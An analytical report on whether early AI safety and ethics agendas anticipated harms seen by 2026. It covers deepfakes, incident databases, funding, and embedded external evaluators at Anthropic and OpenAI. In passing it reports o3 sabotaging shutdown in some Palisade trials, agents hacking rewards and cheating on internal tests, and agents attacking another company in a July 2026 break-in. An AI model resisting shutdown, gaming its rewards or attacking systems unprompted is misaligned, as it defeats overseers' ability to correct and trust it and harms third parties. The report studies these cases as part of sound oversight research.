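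In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The numbers have since grown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre is a long-standing critic of X, and its count included images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudity. The child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

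Political deepfakes have done less damage than many people feared. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated content changed the results of the British, French or European elections of 2024. Research from 2018 correctly identified deepfakes as a threat but concentrated on their political use, which has directly harmed fewer people than their other uses.

### The interim score

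Only the first of the five agendas had a large grant programme attached, so this table counts a harm as prioritised if the text called for specific work on it and as listed if the text only mentioned it or something close to it. Excluded harms include those in a category that an agenda ruled out, such as misuse in 2016. The last column covers the common themes of the 84 guidelines, and a few of them may well have gone further.

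| Harm | Priorities, 2015 | Concrete Problems, 2016 | Asilomar, 2017 | Malicious Use, 2018 | Guidelines, to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Prioritised | Excluded | Listed | Prioritised | Listed |
| Fraud by impersonation | Absent | Excluded | Absent | Prioritised | Absent |
| Gaming of tests and goals | Prioritised | Prioritised | Listed | Excluded | Absent |
| Discriminatory decisions | Absent | Excluded | Absent | Excluded | Prioritised |
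| Emotional dependence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Excluded | Listed |
| Sexual deepfakes | Absent | Excluded | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Prioritised | Listed | Prioritised | Excluded | Absent |

Leaving aside catastrophe, which has not happened, no agenda prioritised more than two of the six harms. Together, the agendas prioritised all but emotional dependence and sexual deepfakes. A narrow agenda does little damage if others cover what it leaves out, as happened with misuse.

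The score depends on which harms are counted. These six are on the list because they are well documented or much discussed in 2026. Adding job losses would improve the score for 2015, and a list made in 2036 may be quite different.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases may be a less arbitrary way to choose the harms. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Its volunteers and editors collect reports, mostly from the news, of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the database, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

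These totals are a poor measure of how much harm AI does, because a single incident can be one wrongful arrest or three million images. Journalists may report the first crash of a new kind of car but not the hundredth, and English-language news is easier for the editors to find. Victims of sexual deepfakes and fraud often tell nobody. Emotional dependence develops gradually, so there may be no event to report until someone dies.

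Differences in how often the press reports each kind of harm can reverse their ranking in the database. Suppose 1,000 people suffer one kind of harm and 20 suffer another, but the press reports 1% of the first kind and 90% of the second. The database would then contain 10 cases of the first and 18 of the second, and the rarer harm would appear almost twice as common.

Incidents inside AI companies are even harder to count. The public learned of the July 2026 break-in partly because the agents had attacked another company. An agent that cheats on an internal test may leave no evidence outside the company. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

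Mengyi Wei and Zhixuan Zhou (2022) examined 150 cases from the AI Incident Database and found problems that AI ethics guidelines also covered, such as racial discrimination and threats to physical safety. They suspected that the guidelines had achieved little because they were vague. Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and that there were large gaps in research on what happens after release, including on persuasive and addictive features. This is consistent with early agendas having missed emotional dependence, though companies may study their users without publishing the results.

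Counts of papers can mislead as badly as counts of incidents. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers and found ethics-related words in at most about one title in 80 at the leading AI and robotics conferences. Their keywords included "privacy" and "moral" but not "fairness" or "safety", so the search missed some of the most relevant work.

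*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader search, with more than 200 keywords and a language model, to find 6,442 relevant papers from 2020 to 2025. It classed 2,874 as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics, so neither field dominated, but 83% of collaborations were within one field or the other. That division might help explain why both agendas can miss a harm that involves both fields. For example, a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager has been given a badly chosen goal and also injures a vulnerable person. The search covered only conference papers, so it would have excluded *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a preprint, even if that had been recent enough.

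### The absence of a catastrophe

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale that Russell and colleagues had in mind, but a decade without one is weak evidence about a rare event. It therefore gives little support to some critics' view that early researchers worried about the wrong thing. If the risk had been 1% a year since 2015, the chance of getting through 11 years without a catastrophe would still be 0.99^11, or about 90%. Someone who initially thought a 1% annual risk and no risk were equally likely should now put the probability of the 1% risk at about 47%, down from 50%.

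Even this calculation assumes that every year was equally dangerous. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use past survival to estimate the danger of extinction from natural causes. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). People have survived the last 100 centuries, which gives about 1% for the coming century. The argument works reasonably well for asteroids, because nature has changed little in that time. AI has changed a great deal. The systems of 2015 could not have taken over anything, so their failure to do so reveals almost nothing about the systems of 2026. (If a catastrophe killed everybody, there would also be nobody left to record that the warning had been right. This matters less for smaller disasters, which would leave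 survivors.)

The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the early work prevented one. Critch and Krueger wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of had discussed the risk of human extinction at length, so even the grade "prioritised" overstates the attention that risk received.

A fairer test checks the smaller predictions that the larger fear depends on. In 2015 Russell and colleagues expected that capable systems might manipulate their own rewards and avoid being turned off. The agents at OpenAI did something close to manipulating their rewards. In 2025 the research group Palisade told the model o3 to allow itself to be shut down, and it sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 trials. The setup was artificial and nothing was at stake, so the result is evidence that such behaviour can occur, but not that it will end in disaster.

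The concern would look weaker now if systems had become far more capable without ever behaving like this. The early researchers were right about some components of the risk, but its size remains unknown. Whether they were right to prioritize it also depends on how much research in 2015 could do about machines that did not yet exist. Ten years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, researchers understand reward hacking much better, but OpenAI's agents still hacked their rewards.

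## Setting AI safety research priorities

Funders of AI safety research have to divide their money between harms that are already happening and a catastrophe that may never happen. Earlier ethics agendas can show them which kinds of concern tend to get lost, but are much less useful for judging how likely any one harm is.

### Does worry about extinction distract from other harms?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It argued that, historically, the greatest risks have come from people who use a technology to gather power and wealth. The company leaders who had signed were well placed to do this, and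 rules aimed at future rogue systems could protect their position.

Lazar and colleagues also expected people using AI systems to do serious damage long before a system did so by itself. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could predict. Researchers could already work on harms such as inequality and threats to freedom, and there is little reason to trust a society that neglects those harms to handle harder problems.

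The older cases only partly support the argument from history. Russian operators in Kherson chose to attack civilians with drones, and Google, if the rulings against it are right, used its position to keep out competitors. But nobody was seeking power when robots crushed maintenance workers, or when an experimental treatment gave children leukaemia. The evidence for the prediction about timing is stronger. Criminals were using AI for fraud by 2019, well before OpenAI's agents attacked another company unprompted in July 2026. For hacking, though, the agents' attack came less than a year after the first well-documented large campaign by people using AI.

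Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic AI risk. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but not about grant budgets, where money spent on one project is unavailable for others.

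Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to the habit of defining AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. On their definition, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or deploying AI. Work on bias, privacy and the concentration of power would count. They think the label matters because it affects whom researchers read and work with, and whom officials treat as experts.

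They want funders and governments to judge each project on its merits. This is not an argument against studying catastrophes, since such a project might win. But comparing projects requires a common measure of harm, and for social media, the harm that affected the most people was not the one that led to the largest settlements. Their definition could also increase competition for money by putting projects that now have separate funders into one budget.

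Defenders of research on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, reply that people cannot learn from such a catastrophe afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2002. Researchers redesigned the viruses they used after the leukaemia cases in Paris and London, but extinction would leave nobody to make corrections. This is a strong reason not to wait for proof. However, it does not help estimate how likely the catastrophe is, and it applies less to smaller accidents that might come first. Investigators learned a good deal from the July 2026 break-in, for instance.

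### Lazar's technological horizon

In 2025 Lazar proposed that ethicists look no further ahead than the "technological horizon", which covers the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they now know about AI and society. Within this horizon, an ethicist imagines a plausible extension of today's systems, holds institutions roughly constant, and asks which hazards and opportunities would follow. The conclusion is conditional, so it can be useful even if nobody builds the system.

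His main example is AI agents. A few large platform companies already have great power over their users, and an agent that handles someone's shopping and messages could give the company that owns it even more. Designers and regulators can work on that hazard now without forecasting how capable agents will become.

Lazar thinks such work is most valuable under four conditions:

- progress is fast
- products follow quickly from discoveries
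- the outcome could be very good or very bad
- people can still influence it

He believes AI meets all four, although he accepts that people dispute how quickly discoveries become products. He also credits early research on biased algorithms with keeping discrimination by AI below the level many people feared. That would be a prevention effect, but he doesn't compare places with and without the research, so the fears may instead have been too high.

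Extreme scenarios can fall within the horizon. Lazar sees a real chance that AI will transform nearly every part of society within a decade. If so, the companies now in the lead will probably build that AI, using designs similar to today's, and ethicists know enough to start work. Someone who expects transformative AI to be a completely different kind of machine would put it beyond the horizon. The proposal therefore doesn't settle the dispute about catastrophe, but it clarifies what evidence the two sides would need.

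The weak point of Lazar's method is its assumption that institutions stay much the same. The method would probably have caught the deaths of factory workers and the side effects of gene therapy, but probably not online tracking or the incitement in Myanmar, which followed later changes in who could do business on the internet and who could afford to use it. AI may change institutions faster than the internet did.

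### A worked example

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A addresses a catastrophe with a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the funder prefers. Programme B addresses a harm with a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 20. The expected losses are:

A: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

B: 0.8 × 20 = 16

Programme A addresses the bigger problem. Suppose the funder decides that early agendas have missed so much that the probability of the harm A addresses should be only 0.01. A's expected loss then falls to 10, below B's 16, so B moves ahead. The order changes when the probability for A drops below 0.016.

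Bostrom's point about learning also lowers the estimate of B's loss. If that loss builds up evenly over ten years and people halve the yearly amount from the fourth year onwards, the total falls from 20 to 13 and the expected loss from 16 to 10.4, only slightly above A's discounted figure of 10.

Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but the value of funding a programme also depends on its chance of solving that problem. If each programme has a 10% chance of preventing its harm, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1.6, so A still ranks first. If A has a 2% chance and B a 25% chance, A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, so B ranks first even without any discount for past misses. B ranks first whenever its chance of success is more than about three times A's (50/16 ≈ 3.1). A low chance of success is often a better objection to research on catastrophes than an appeal to history, because a funder can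 check it against what researchers have achieved so far.

A third programme, C, might help against several harms at once, for example by training independent investigators to examine AI systems. Suppose it has only a 6% chance of preventing each of the two harms, but also has a 6% chance of preventing other harms that nobody has listed, with an expected loss of 20. The table gives the value of each programme when A and B both have a 10% chance of success.

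| Probability of the catastrophe | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

C comes first in both rows, although it is weaker than the specialised programme against each listed harm. The funder can choose it without deciding whether the chance of the catastrophe is 5% or 1%. But the result depends on invented numbers. If C had a 3% chance of success instead of 6%, it would come second in both rows. Applicants can also easily claim that their work will help with everything.

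### Why past misses cannot supply the discount

Cutting A's probability from 0.05 to 0.01 requires evidence that is about five times as likely if the catastrophe is not coming as if it is, because the odds have to fall from 1:19 to 1:99 (99/19 ≈ 5.2).

A record of missed harms shows that lists of expected harms are incomplete. This is a reason to raise the estimate for unlisted harms, such as the 20 in Programme C, but not to lower the estimate for a harm on the list.

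The relevant evidence would be how often prioritised harms failed to appear. Most of the harms prioritised in the five older agendas did appear, and precautions may explain the main exceptions. The review of 88 alleged false alarms left the rate too uncertain to use. Even an accurate rate might not apply to a machine that escapes human control, because none of the older agendas contains anything much like it.

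Discounting estimates of AI risk because technology forecasts have a poor record can also count the same doubt twice. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI was between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Some respondents had presumably already allowed for that poor record in their answers.

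Historical evidence can't prove that 0.05 is right either. The survey records opinions, and experts have no track record on this question. The result also depends on the assumed size of the loss. If it were a million instead of 1,000, A would beat B even at a probability of 1 in 50,000. Critics can fairly ask for evidence about how the catastrophe would happen, because otherwise people could justify any priority by assuming a large enough loss.

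### Who pays for the research

No complete public account of AI safety spending exists, partly because AI companies do much of the research themselves and rarely report what it costs. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese, who compiled grant records, estimated that the organization spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. In February 2025 it offered roughly $40 million for technical research in 21 areas.

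Governments pay for some of this work too. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund's partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business.

Research on AI's present harms often has different funders from research on catastrophic risks. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative on how AI affects areas such as democracy, education and work. That is about $100 million a year, more than twice McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy in 2023, though much of it will probably pay for things other than research. Because the donors differ, a grant for studying catastrophes seldom reduces the budget for studying privacy. The complaint that work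 on catastrophes distracts from present harms applies more to a government institute or a company's safety team, since each has to divide one budget.

Outside funding is not always fully independent of the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Both were giving to AI safety before Anthropic existed, which suggests that their concern led to the investment and not the reverse. Still, someone who owns part of a company has a reason to prefer research on making its products safe to research on whether it should build them. The genome project's ethics programme similarly neglected the question of whether the project itself was worthwhile.

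Independent funding is meant to correct this kind of bias, and it costs little by industry standards. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donations fund METR, although AI companies also give it access to their models and free use of them.

The best evidence that the source of funding changes research comes from medicine. Sally Crowe and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments that British patients and clinicians most wanted evaluated with the treatments in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians prioritized, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Non-commercial trials matched these priorities more closely than commercial ones did, but a large gap remained.

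### What outside evaluators can see and publish

An independently funded evaluator also needs access to the company's systems. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the July 2026 break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

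In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. But Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over what METR publishes.

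In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* publish the detailed terms of two of these pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
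|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
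| Other limits on publication | No veto | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All three organisations can disclose how such limits affected their conclusions, and this right has already proved useful. In November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers at least know that this evidence is missing.

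Outsiders still have to trust METR for much of the result. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4 to provide the full report, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Her reason is plausible, since a document that explains how a company got faster could help its rivals do the same. But Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, and outsiders cannot check its decision.

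METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds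 Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's voluntary pilots but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Today's evaluators have much better inside knowledge than the scholars the genome project paid, but less freedom to publish. OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff resembles the control over membership that caused friction in the genome project's 1996 dispute, though the stated grounds here are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

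Voluntary terms can also hide who has dropped out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The rules of the exercise allowed a company to leave without public notice, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn over a bad result.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to AI companies to be a real check on them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges's stronger objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold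 is some evidence that social ties have not silenced it, though one case can't rule out subtler effects.

All four pilots at OpenAI focus on how models behave during training and internal use, or on whether monitors would catch bad behaviour. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for manipulation, but none of the pilots is mainly about how ChatGPT affects its users. This emphasis is understandable after the July break-in, but it would do little to correct the early agendas' neglect of emotional dependence.

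### Recovering other lost concerns

Independent funding and access address the influence of companies and funders. Agendas also miss concerns because experts choose topics they know, because each group thinks another is responsible, or because a list stays in use after conditions change.

**Publishing a list of excluded questions, with reasons,** would help most when everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with a problem, as the genome project's advisers did with commercialisation. It takes a few pages and some phone calls. The evidence that it works is mixed. Amodei and colleagues said in 2016 that they were leaving out deliberate misuse, and Brundage and colleagues covered it two years later. But when Baltimore announced his exclusions in 1975, nobody arranged a second meeting to discuss them. Researchers should therefore name, for each excluded question, a group that has agreed to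 take it up.

Transluce plans something similar on a small scale. It will report which kinds of access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. For companies, the main drawback may be legal. A firm that records a danger it has decided not to study creates evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may advise it to write less.

Giving seats to affected outsiders addresses experts' tendency to choose familiar problems. Patients' groups helped raise the problems of family studies in the genome project, but inviting a wider group to Asilomar in 2025 had mixed results. For AI, obvious candidates include teenagers who use chatbots, their parents, and people targeted by sexual deepfakes.

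Outsiders need to be paid for their time and travel, and they need the technical material explained to them. Organisers have to decide who speaks for millions of users, and whoever chooses the outsiders can choose people likely to agree with them. A panel that only comments at the end, as the NIH's did in 1976, will have less influence than one that helps write the first list of priorities.

Revising research priorities on a schedule, using incident data, would suit harms that appear only after a product spreads. The NIH did something like this when it relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as test results came in. AI incident reports are a weaker basis for revision than those test results, because they mostly reflect what journalists notice.

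Aviation has a better reporting system. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation by reporting it promptly. A similar system for AI could cover cheating on internal tests, which outsiders otherwise rarely hear about. Reports of near misses are especially useful for catastrophic risks, since nobody can wait for data on the catastrophe itself. If funders revise their priorities too often, researchers abandon projects before they produce anything. A funder could avoid this by reviewing its priorities every two years but letting existing grants finish.

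**A reserve for unlisted harms** is the only one of these remedies that does not require anyone to identify the missing concern in advance. The genome programme had no formal reserve, but its grant holders could change topics, and some of its most useful work began that way. If a funder with $100 million holds back $10 million, it gives up the least promising tenth of its planned projects, so it should lose less than a tenth of the plan's expected value.

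The larger risk is that the reserve goes to whatever frightens people that year, as pornography did in 1995. A funder could guard against this by asking applicants to explain how the harm would happen and to cite at least one documented case or near miss. That rule would have admitted proposals on the deaths of factory workers in 2006. It would also have excluded most proposals on AI catastrophe in 2015, because applicants could have described a mechanism but had no incident to cite. The rule therefore suits the reserve better than the main budget.
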